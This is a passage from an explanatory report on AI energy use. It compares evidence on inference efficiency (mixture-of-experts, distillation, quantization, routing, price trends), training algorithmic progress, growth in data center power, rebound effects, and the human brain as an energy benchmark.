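With p = 1/32, a single request needs 3% of the experts, a batch of 16 needs 40%, and a batch of 128 needs 98%. For the largest batch, the chip must fetch almost the whole model from memory at every step, though each fetch serves many requests. Yang and Armour did a similar calculation for two large Qwen models and got 27–97% for batches of 14 to 131 requests. The need to fetch so many experts helps explain why Chung and colleagues, in the comparison described earlier, found that a tenfold reduction in arithmetic reduced energy only 3.56-fold.

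All the experts must also fit in fast memory. Yang and Armour ran the same two Qwen models, which activate 10 and 17 billion parameters, on a chip whose fast memory could hold only part of each. The rest sat in slower memory attached to the chip's ordinary processor. Each token took 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy as they would have expected from the number of active parameters, and the runs took 7 to 19 times as long.

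Mixture-of-experts seems to help mainly in more capable models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) plots the cost of running open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against their error rates. Dense models were cheapest at low accuracy, but in this sample they stopped improving at an error rate of around 40%. At lower error rates, most of the cheapest models for a given accuracy were mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that experts stop being useful below some minimum size, which would explain why dividing a small model into experts doesn't help. The mixture-of-experts models were also newer on average, so other improvements probably account for some of their advantage.

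### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model needs less arithmetic and memory traffic per token and leaves room in memory for larger batches. Oviedo and colleagues cite 5- to 10-fold reductions in energy use. They note that reasoning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek R1, performed about as well as models three to five times larger.

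Benchmarks may exaggerate these savings. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A small model that matches a large one on a mathematics test may give worse answers on an unfamiliar task.

### Quantization

Quantization means storing a model's parameters in fewer bits, and often doing its arithmetic in fewer bits too. Decoding consists largely of fetching parameters from memory, so halving their size can save a lot of energy even if the arithmetic gets no faster.

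Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of 16-bit and 8-bit model versions that the models' developers had published. The 8-bit versions used 27% less energy on average, and the median score changed by only 0.15 points. *Intelligence per Watt* tested eight Qwen and Gemma models on three sets of reasoning questions. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5, but accuracy dropped by about 2.5 percentage points each time the number of bits was halved.

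Two differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. The second study converted models itself when the developer had not published a version with shorter parameters, and a developer can tune the conversion more carefully. It also measured energy mainly with one request at a time, when fetching parameters is most of the work and shorter parameters help the most. In full batches, the chip uses more of its energy for arithmetic and for each request's stored results. Neither difference explains Chung and colleagues' finding that 8-bit models used more energy than 16-bit ones in batches of 8 to 16, so the quality of the software for each number format evidently matters too.

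Quantizing a large model can be better than choosing a small one, even though quantization reduces accuracy. Qwen3-14B at 4 bits answered 49.0% of a set of graduate-level questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for Qwen3-4B at 16 bits.

### Savings from serving software

Services can save energy by changing how they run their models. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, instead of generating them one by one. Oviedo and colleagues report that this speeds up output two- to threefold. Other systems run prefill and decoding on separate chips, so that each chip can suit its task.

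A service can also send easy questions to small models. *Intelligence per Watt* simulated a day with 80 million queries, which a router divided between four small models on Apple computers and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model in a data center. With a router that chose correctly 80% of the time, the service used 64% less energy than if it had sent every query to the large model. Misrouted queries fell back to the large model, so answer quality did not fall. The saving came from using smaller models and not from the Apple chips, which were less efficient than data center chips.

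Oviedo and colleagues estimated how much further such changes could reduce the energy of an ordinary query, using only techniques already in use or close to it. Better models alone would bring the median from 0.31 Wh to 0.08 Wh, better serving alone to 0.11 Wh, and better hardware and cooling alone to 0.16 Wh. Together they might cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20, which is less than the product of the most optimistic figures because the techniques overlap.

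### Measured energy over time

Only two of these studies measured how energy efficiency changed from one generation of models to the next, and they reached different conclusions.

*Intelligence per Watt* ran the best small model of each year (at most 20 billion active parameters) on the best chip that an individual or small office might own, one request at a time. The questions came from real chats, reasoning problems and academic tests.

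| Year | Model | Chip | Correct answers | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 1.7 from chips. The factor of 3.1 is the increase in correct answers, from 23.2% to 71.3%, at roughly similar power. It does not measure how much less energy the same answer takes, and it can grow by at most another factor of 1.4, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

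The factor of 1.7 from chips is the fall in calculated average power, from 293 watts for the first pair to 171 for the last. This comparison may overstate the Apple chip's efficiency, because the study measured only the chip's graphics section, while the readings for Nvidia's cards include their memory. Yang and Armour found that the whole package of the GB10, an Nvidia chip of similar design, used 1.69 times as much energy as its graphics section. A similar ratio for the Apple chip would cancel almost all of the gain from chips.

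Accuracy per joule, which also depends on how quickly the answer arrives, rose much faster, increasing 18-fold in 16 months. Models again contributed a factor of about 3, and chips the rest. These measurements were made one request at a time, which is when faster memory helps most, so the gain from chips is probably a poor guide to large services. Serving 64 requests together on a B200 gave 11 to 20 times the accuracy per joule of serving one.

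Yang and Armour compared old and new models on the same machines with full batches, which removes the effect of better chips. On each of three machines, they divided each configuration's energy by its score and checked whether the result changed with the model's release date. Energy per point rose by 7%, 18% and 77% a year, but the estimates were so uncertain that all three are consistent with no change.

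Among configurations without reasoning, scores rose 22–29% a year. But newer reasoning models used more energy, and on two of the machines energy use grew at least as fast as the scores. When a developer replaced a model with a new one of the same size, energy per point fell by a median of only 3%. New versions without reasoning typically scored 7.6 points higher on about the same energy.

The best results improved far more than the average. The lowest energy per point on each machine fell 32-fold, 12-fold and 5-fold compared with the oldest configurations in the sample. A record can only improve as more models enter a sample, so these figures will look better than an average. Energy per point also favours small, weak models, since a model can set a record by using very little energy even if it answers badly. Yang and Armour avoid such ratios in their main comparison for this reason. They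 also warn that their sample contains few models from before mid-2025 and does not represent the whole field.

### Prices at a fixed score

Prices offer a longer list of models and a way to hold quality constant, but they are an indirect guide to energy. Gundlach and colleagues collected the lowest price per token for each model from archived web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used on each of three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a mock AIME contest, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems. They then fitted this equation:

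log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). This scale stretches out the top and bottom of the range, so going from 90% to 96% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 73%. The coefficient c is the change in the price of a fixed score over time.

The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The table compares these results with those for all models.

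| Models in the sample | GPQA-Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) |
| Best open-weight models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| All models | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) |
| All open-weight models | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) |

*Factor by which the price of a fixed score fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals.*

For the best models, prices fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On SWE-bench Verified the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it is based on only 13 data points and is consistent with no progress.

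To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models. Anyone may host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They divided the fall in these prices by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the rest, a factor of about 3 a year, to algorithms. But they treated a 30% annual gain in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost, which slightly overstates hardware's contribution. Correcting this raises the factor for algorithms to about 3.5 a year.

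Prices of closed models fell faster than this, especially on the mathematics contest, which suggests that companies were also accepting lower profit margins. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, similarly links irregular price falls around May 2024 to cheap open models, which may have forced down the prices of later closed ones.

Epoch AI reaches a similar rate from a simpler comparison. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost almost three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold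 a year.

### Why earlier estimates were so much higher

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, and fastest at the highest levels. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a much slower fall and give three reasons for the difference.

The earlier study measured the price per token and ignored how many tokens each model used. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a reasoning model writes five times as many, the cost of an answer only halves. The price per token can also understate the savings. In the FrontierMath example, it rose while the cost of the same result fell.

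The earlier data also covered a different period, April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. That period includes the first year of commercial competition, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

Finally, the earlier study had only about a tenth as many models for each benchmark, so one steep price drop can determine the result. A tenfold drop in four months gives an annual rate of 1,000-fold, even if the price then stays flat. Epoch AI has since acknowledged that the earlier estimate does not account for reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to models trained to do well on particular benchmarks.

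Both studies did find that prices fall fastest for the most capable models. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. The first model to reach a new level is usually large and expensive, and distilled or sparser models can soon replace it. At lower levels, developers had already made most of the easy savings.

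### The rising cost of the best answers

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark grew 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching a fixed score fell. Developers set new records with larger models and longer reasoning, and the extra computation outweighed the fall in the price per token. Among the best models for their price, progress on GPQA-Diamond would have been about half as fast if the cost of running the test had stayed constant. Holding the cost constant would have slowed progress much less in mathematics and software, possibly because additional training improved those skills without making each answer more expensive.

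The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this burden will persist. Developers increasingly improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, and he thinks it helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well. Users pay for those outputs every time, whereas a developer pays for training once. Epoch AI accepts much of this but points out that the cost of each new ability falls quickly once a model has it. If the cost fell tenfold each year, a task that first cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Ord's argument therefore applies to users who need the newest ability immediately, while those who can wait benefit from the price declines Epoch AI describes.

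### Energy use in working services

The IEA states that energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. That rate is hard to believe for ordinary queries over more than one year. A typical query took about 0.3 Wh in 2025, so it would have taken 30 Wh in 2023 if energy use had fallen tenfold each year. A widely cited estimate from 2023 was only 2.9 Wh, and Oviedo and colleagues consider even that too high because it assumed no batching. The IEA's claim is more plausible for tasks of fixed difficulty, since a small model in 2025 could often do what had required a much larger one in 2023.

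The best support for the claim comes from Google, where Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in a year. The figure was measured on a working service and covers everything from the models to the idle machines, but two things limit how much it shows about progress in general.

A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies that Google's figure a year earlier was very high, at about 8 Wh. That is around 26 times Epoch AI's estimate for an answer from GPT-4o, which was released at about that time. Google may have been running large models with small batches or many idle machines, and the savings from correcting that kind of waste can't be repeated.

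The measurement also follows the median prompt, which can change over time. If Google moved simple questions to a smaller model, or if people began to ask shorter ones, the median energy use would fall even if an answer of a given quality took as much energy as before. Long prompts could also use more energy every year without changing the median.

### What each estimate holds fixed

| Source | What changed over time | What stayed fixed | Improvement per year |
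|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence per Watt* | Best small model and chip | One request at a time | 2.3-fold per watt; about 9-fold per joule |
| Yang and Armour | All tested models | Chips; full batches | None detectable |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all licences | Best models, chips and profit margins | Score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight | Best open models | Score; hardware prices | About 3-fold; 3.5-fold when corrected |
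| Cottier and colleagues | Price per token | Score, but not answer length | 10- to 1,000-fold |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Everything in one service | Nothing except the product | 33-fold |

The sharpest apparent conflict is between a large fall in prices and no trend in measured energy, but it mostly disappears when the two studies' results are compared for the same kind of sample. Among all open-weight models, including poor ones, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. Dividing by the 30% annual gain in hardware performance per dollar leaves a factor of about 0.93, which means the price would have risen slightly without better hardware. Yang and Armour also tested open-weight models of all kinds, on unchanging hardware, and found no improvement in energy use. Both studies found large gains among the best models.

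The cost of reaching a given ability depends on the best models, since a buyer can ignore the rest. For these models, the open-weight price trend gives the most useful estimate of energy use. Better algorithms save chip time, which reduces energy and cost by about the same proportion. Multiplying the corrected algorithmic gain of about 3.5-fold a year by the 1.4-fold annual gain in chip efficiency implies that the energy needed falls about 5-fold a year. Given the confidence intervals, the fall could be anywhere from about 2-fold to 12-fold. The estimate also assumes that hosting companies' margins on open models did not change much.

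This rate may not last. Epoch AI expects that below some number of parameters, models will be too small for strong general abilities, no matter how developers distil them. Batches can grow only until memory is full, and developers can remove only a few more bits from each number. Yang and Armour tested models released as late as August 2026, but none released after April had beaten the existing records for energy per point.

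## The energy to train a model, and why total power use still rises

The energy it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls roughly 3.8-fold a year. Better algorithms and data contribute a factor of about 2.7, and better chips 1.4. But leading companies train for higher performance each year, using more than four times as much computation in their largest runs, so the energy of those runs roughly triples even with better chips. The factor of 2.7 is the least certain, with published estimates ranging from less than 2 to about 60.

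### Estimating progress in training methods

Researchers rarely retrain old models with new methods, so they usually estimate algorithmic efficiency from the published results of many models. They fit an equation that predicts performance from computation and release date, then use it to estimate how much less computation a model released a year later needs to reach the same performance.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. (Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu also wrote the study of CMOS limits described earlier.) They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better, and fitted this equation:

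loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

A model's effective parameter count is its actual parameter count multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its release date. Effective data is defined the same way, with its own factor. Training computation is proportional to parameters times data, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the sum of the two factors' growth rates.

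By this method, reaching a given loss took half as much computation after every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 months (a 6.3-fold reduction each year) to 14.3 months (1.8-fold). Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. The ten that predicted best gave a similar median of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

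At this rate, efficiency would have increased about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues found no gain that large between any two models in their data. They also warned that recent innovations might do little for small models, so the result doesn't show that a tiny model could now match a large one.

The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption can bias the result in either direction. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho accepts the criticism and says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

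### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments with small models to look for the inventions that could explain a 22,000-fold rise in efficiency. (Gundlach also led the study of AI prices described earlier.) They started with the LSTM, a type of neural network that was standard before researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Almost all language models now use transformers.

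Most individual changes saved less than half the computation. Together, the transformer and all the later changes tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their individual gains. Adding published estimates of the gains from mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raised the total to about 76 times. That left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

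Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly poor loss, it needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times less. They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated these gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
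|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The second change corrected a mistake in how developers divided computation between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to put most of any extra computation into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that model size and the amount of data should grow at the same rate. Following the earlier advice wasted little computation in small training runs but more and more in larger ones.

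On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total. The total equals about 2.1-fold a year since 2012, compared with 2.7-fold in the earlier study. It depends on extrapolating from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOP to a scale five orders of magnitude larger, so a small error in the slope would change the 352 figure a great deal.

Scale dependence also means that measured progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and never changes the method. Its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with size, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

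Algorithmic progress has been slow for very small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have saved only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware if it improved twofold every two years. But an H100 can do 10^16 FLOP in about ten seconds. A run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would take 128 H100s a little over two days at the 54% utilization that Patel and Nishball measured, and cost about $13,500 at $2 per chip-hour. A small company can therefore already benefit from most of the gains in the table, but not from any that appear only at 10^26 FLOP.

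Frontier developers benefit more, but only while they keep increasing the computation they use. They also need large experiments to find the best methods, since a change that looks useless in a small test may work well at full scale. If a shortage of chips or power stopped training runs from growing, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most frontier progress to computation, which grew almost 5,000-fold in its data, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5. But it also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach a given capability, and that better technology had its largest effects below the frontier. Large effects below the frontier are compatible with scale dependence, because even the models companies now sell as small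 are hundreds of times larger than the largest in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, which had 29 million parameters.

### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han paired training recipes from GPT-2 to the much newer OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025. Most of the improvement came from the newer datasets, which are larger and more carefully filtered, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered little. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that algorithms improve only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are fixed.

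Some of the savings from better data don't count the energy used by another model. Developers often train on text generated by a larger model, or distil the larger model directly. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT and took 3% as much computation to train, excluding the computation used to train BERT itself. Distillation therefore means that reproducing an existing capability takes much less energy, but it doesn't reduce the energy needed to reach that capability for the first time.

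### The dispute over catch-up

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, defines catch-up progress as the fall in the computation needed to match a capability some model has already reached. It estimates that this computation fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, MIRI identified the models that reached the score with less training computation than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The slopes showed the computation needed to reach a given score falling by between 2-fold and about 30,000-fold a year. The median was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was 57-fold.

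The steepest line, for a score of 45, is misleading. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in the data to reach that score. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached it with roughly a tenth of the computation. xAI had used a lot of computation for that score, so the drop doesn't mean that training methods improved tenfold in a week.

One critic argued that the whole result came from two models with very large training runs for their ability, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When MIRI's author removed both, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The two models are therefore a good reason to prefer the median, but they don't explain why the estimate is so much higher than 2.7-fold.

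Other differences probably explain the gap between the two estimates. The MIRI estimate includes distillation and some of the training done after a model has learned from general text, both of which Ho and colleagues left out. Developers are also more likely to have tuned newer models for benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. Reasoning models can reach the same score with less training because they use more computation for each answer. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat a Qwen model from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the training computation, but it costs more to run because its answers are much longer.

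Some evidence supports slower rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. From this, Epoch AI calculates that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year. Ho's own guess for all training, including the later stages, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2- and 50-fold.

### From computation to energy

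Training energy is the number of FLOP divided by the FLOP the system delivers per joule, so savings from using fewer FLOP multiply with savings from more efficient chips. If the FLOP needed for a fixed result fall 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and chips deliver 1.4 times as many FLOP per joule each year, the energy needed falls 2.7 × 1.4 = 3.8-fold a year. The table applies the same calculation to the other estimates.

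| Estimate | Fall in computation per year | Fall in energy per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at growing scale | 2.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, general text training | 2.7-fold (1.8–6.3) | 3.8-fold (2.5–8.9) |
| Ho's guess for all training | 10-fold (2–50) | 14-fold (3–70) |
| MIRI, median for catch-up | 16-fold | 22-fold |

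The 3.8-fold estimate is more uncertain than its interval implies. With newer data, Epoch AI's interval for the algorithmic gain widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, which would put the yearly fall in energy between 2-fold and 90-fold. Chip improvements matter less, since the fall would still be 2.7-fold without them. The calculation also assumes that new methods use chips as efficiently as old ones did, which isn't always true of mixture-of-experts models.

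The figure of 3.8 is best read as a historical rate for training on general text. The energy needed to match a recent model is probably falling faster than that, largely because developers can learn from earlier models.

At the 0.29 trillion FLOP per joule that Patel and Nishball calculated for H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 96 gigawatt-hours (GWh), about as much electricity as 9,000 American homes use in a year. If the energy needed for the same result fell 3.8-fold a year, it would take 25 GWh after one year and less than 7 GWh after two.

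### Why the largest runs use more energy

Training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about 5-fold for the most compute-intensive models. The growth has three parts:

training computation = power × FLOP per joule × length of the run

Epoch AI estimates that the power needed to train a frontier model doubles every year. Training compute grows faster, by a factor of 4.4 a year, partly because chips deliver 1.4 times as many FLOP per joule each year. The remaining factor of about 1.6 comes mostly from longer training runs, but also from better utilization and lower-precision number formats. On a logarithmic scale, power accounts for just under half of the growth in compute and chip efficiency for just under a quarter.

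The energy used by a frontier run grows 3.1-fold a year (4.4 ÷ 1.4), faster than its power, because runs are also getting longer. With the higher growth rate of 5-fold in place of 4.4-fold, energy would grow 3.6-fold a year.

Physical computation grows 4.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.7-fold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows about 12-fold a year. Of that growth, a factor of 3.8 comes from getting more out of each joule and a factor of 3.1 from using more joules. If developers had kept their energy use constant, they could still have made a little over half of this progress, again on a logarithmic scale.

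Training runs can't keep getting longer at the same rate. If their length grew 1.6-fold a year, runs would go from three months to a year in about three years, and their chips and methods would be out of date by the time they finished. Once runs stop getting longer, training computation will grow more slowly unless power grows about 3.1-fold a year.

The power used for the largest training runs may already be growing more slowly than the doubling trend. In *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to track the power of the largest run to date. It has risen about twentyfold since GPT-3 in 2020, to over 100 megawatts (MW) in August 2026, or about 1.6-fold a year. The series depends on estimates for individual models and may miss large runs that companies have published little about. Individual models can also go against the trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*,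 OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it put more of its effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW). Power draw would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year from 100 MW in August 2026 to reach even 4 GW.

### From training runs to the world's electricity

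The power capacity of the largest AI data center has grown at about that rate. Epoch AI found that it has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A Meta site due to open its first phase by early 2028 will have a capacity of 1.7 GW, roughly the peak demand of Seattle.

Final training runs use only a small part of AI's total power. AI data centers worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, about 300 times the 100 MW used by the largest run in Poleg's series. Ostrovsky reports that final runs accounted for less than a quarter of research computing at each of three developers, including OpenAI. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and models that were never released. Data centers also need part of the 30 GW to run models for users.

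The IEA estimates that all data centers, including those that don't run AI, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW. Their consumption grew 17% that year, and consumption by AI-focused data centers grew 50%. In the IEA's central projection, data centers use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and consumption by AI-focused data centers triples.

Tripling in five years is 25% growth a year, half the rate of 2025. The IEA expects shortages of memory chips, grid connections and electrical equipment to slow construction. Ostrovsky instead extends the current trend and finds that AI data centers in the United States alone could demand 100 GW by 2030. Running constantly at that power, they would use 876 TWh a year, almost as much as the IEA projects for all data centers worldwide. The IEA and Ostrovsky differ mainly on how much shortages will slow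 growth, and neither expects efficiency gains to stop it.

Ordinary chatbot questions contribute little to this demand. The IEA calculates that if simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data center consumption. Longer reasoning, agents and video contribute much more.

### Rebound or independent demand

Rebound is growth in use, caused by cheaper use, that offsets some or all of an efficiency gain:

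rebound = 1 − (actual energy saving ÷ expected energy saving)

If the energy per task halves and the number of tasks stays the same, total energy use falls by 50%. If the lower cost leads people to run 1.5 times as many tasks, it falls by only 25%. Half the expected saving is lost, which is a rebound of 50%. If they run three times as many, total energy use rises by 50%, a rebound of 200%. Economists call a rebound above 100% the Jevons paradox.

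The formula counts only growth that cheaper use causes. People may also use more AI because it can do new things, because their employers require it or because investors pay for free services. Energy use rising alongside efficiency therefore doesn't prove rebound.

In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) estimated the training energy of 234 models from 2013 to 2025. They used reported run times where possible and otherwise assumed that chips ran at 27% of their peak speed. Their estimate for GPT-4 was 32.8 GWh, including cooling. Both chip efficiency and training energy rose exponentially, and models trained on more efficient chips used more energy. Morand and colleagues suspect a "producer rebound", in which developers use efficiency gains to build larger models.

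That correlation is weak evidence of cause, because any two quantities that grow over time are correlated. Morand and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with rebound. Their test of software is also doubtful, because they measured software efficiency as FLOP per parameter and counted a lower number as better. The Chinchilla correction was to train each parameter on more data, which raises FLOP per parameter but makes training more efficient. Their measure would therefore count one of the largest known algorithmic gains as a loss.

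Power use is growing because AI budgets are growing. If a company spent the same amount on chips every year, its power use would slowly fall. Performance per dollar rises about 30% a year, so each year's chips would provide 1.3 times as much computing capacity as the previous year's. Performance per watt rises 40%, so they would draw 1.3 ÷ 1.4 = 0.93 times as much electricity. But Epoch AI finds that AI development budgets have grown 2- to 3-fold a year, which would raise power use 1.9- to 2.8-fold. That range includes the observed doubling.

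Power use has therefore risen because spending has, but it's unclear how much of that spending was caused by gains in efficiency. History suggests that such gains don't always drive up total energy use. Morand and colleagues cite a study which found that data centers' energy use rose only about 5% between 2012 and 2018, although demand for computation grew exponentially. Companies were moving work from small server rooms to large, efficient facilities, and the savings offset most of the growth in demand.

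The timing of the AI boom also points to causes other than chip efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Chip efficiency did not surge that year, but companies were rushing to compete with ChatGPT, which had come out in late 2022.

AI could not have reached its present scale without efficiency gains. With the methods and chips of five years earlier, the 96 GWh training run would have taken nearly 800 times as much energy, or about 76 TWh, which is 16% of what all data centers used in 2025. No company would have paid for that. Cheaper answers also made it practical to offer free chatbots to hundreds of millions of people.

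Figures for 2025 give a rough idea of the rebound's size. The IEA reports that active users of the major AI services tripled in a year, while electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 1.5-fold, so electricity per user halved. If the energy needed for a given task fell about 5-fold, as price trends for the best open models suggest, then work per user rose 2.5-fold. If lower costs caused only this extra work per user, the rebound would be about 38%. If they also brought in all the new users, it would be about 163%.

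The calculation is crude, because the electricity also covers training and the user counts may overlap. But it shows that the same evidence fits both a modest rebound and the Jevons paradox. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure how much more AI people use when only its price falls, for example by comparing similar customers who pay different prices for the same model.

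## The human brain as an energy benchmark

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 including its share of a data center's cooling and other equipment, which is 85 times the brain's power. The amount of computation the brain does on 20 watts is very uncertain. On a central estimate, the brain is about 36 times as energy-efficient as an H100, but the plausible range is from a third as efficient to 3,600 times as efficient.

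This comparison became part of the debate about takeoff because the brain might show how much room for improvement is left. Jacob Cannell, a deep-learning engineer, argues that the brain is already close to the practical limits of computing, so AI that matches it will have little room to improve. His claim about the brain holds up fairly well, with some qualifications, but his conclusion about takeoff does not follow from it.

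### What the comparison counts

For short pieces of writing, AI may already use less energy than a person. The example chatbot answer described earlier used 0.34 Wh for roughly 400 words, which is what a brain uses in about a minute. Someone who took ten minutes to write the same text would use ten times as much brain energy. An agent request with reasoning uses about 50 Wh, as much as a brain uses in two and a half hours. Whether the agent or a person is more efficient depends on how long the person would need and whether the results are equally good.

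The brain is terribly inefficient at arithmetic. A comment under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) estimates that a person multiplying long numbers performs less than 0.008 FLOP per second. At that rate, each multiplication takes at least 2,500 joules, over three quadrillion times the energy an H100 uses per operation at peak performance.

We can't learn much about the brain as hardware from either comparison. That would require knowing how much computation the brain does while it thinks, which nobody can measure directly.

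### Estimating the brain's computation

Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating the answer.

The method he trusts most starts from the signals between brain cells. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A spike travels along a fibre that branches to many other neurons, and at each junction, or synapse, it changes how likely the receiving neuron is to fire. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate:

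10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 events per second

In the simplest models, a computer needs about one FLOP to represent each event. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per event in case synapses do something more complicated, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Divided among the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons, that is between 100 and a million FLOP per second for each neuron. The upper figure is enough to run models that he expects many computational neuroscientists would consider more detailed than necessary.

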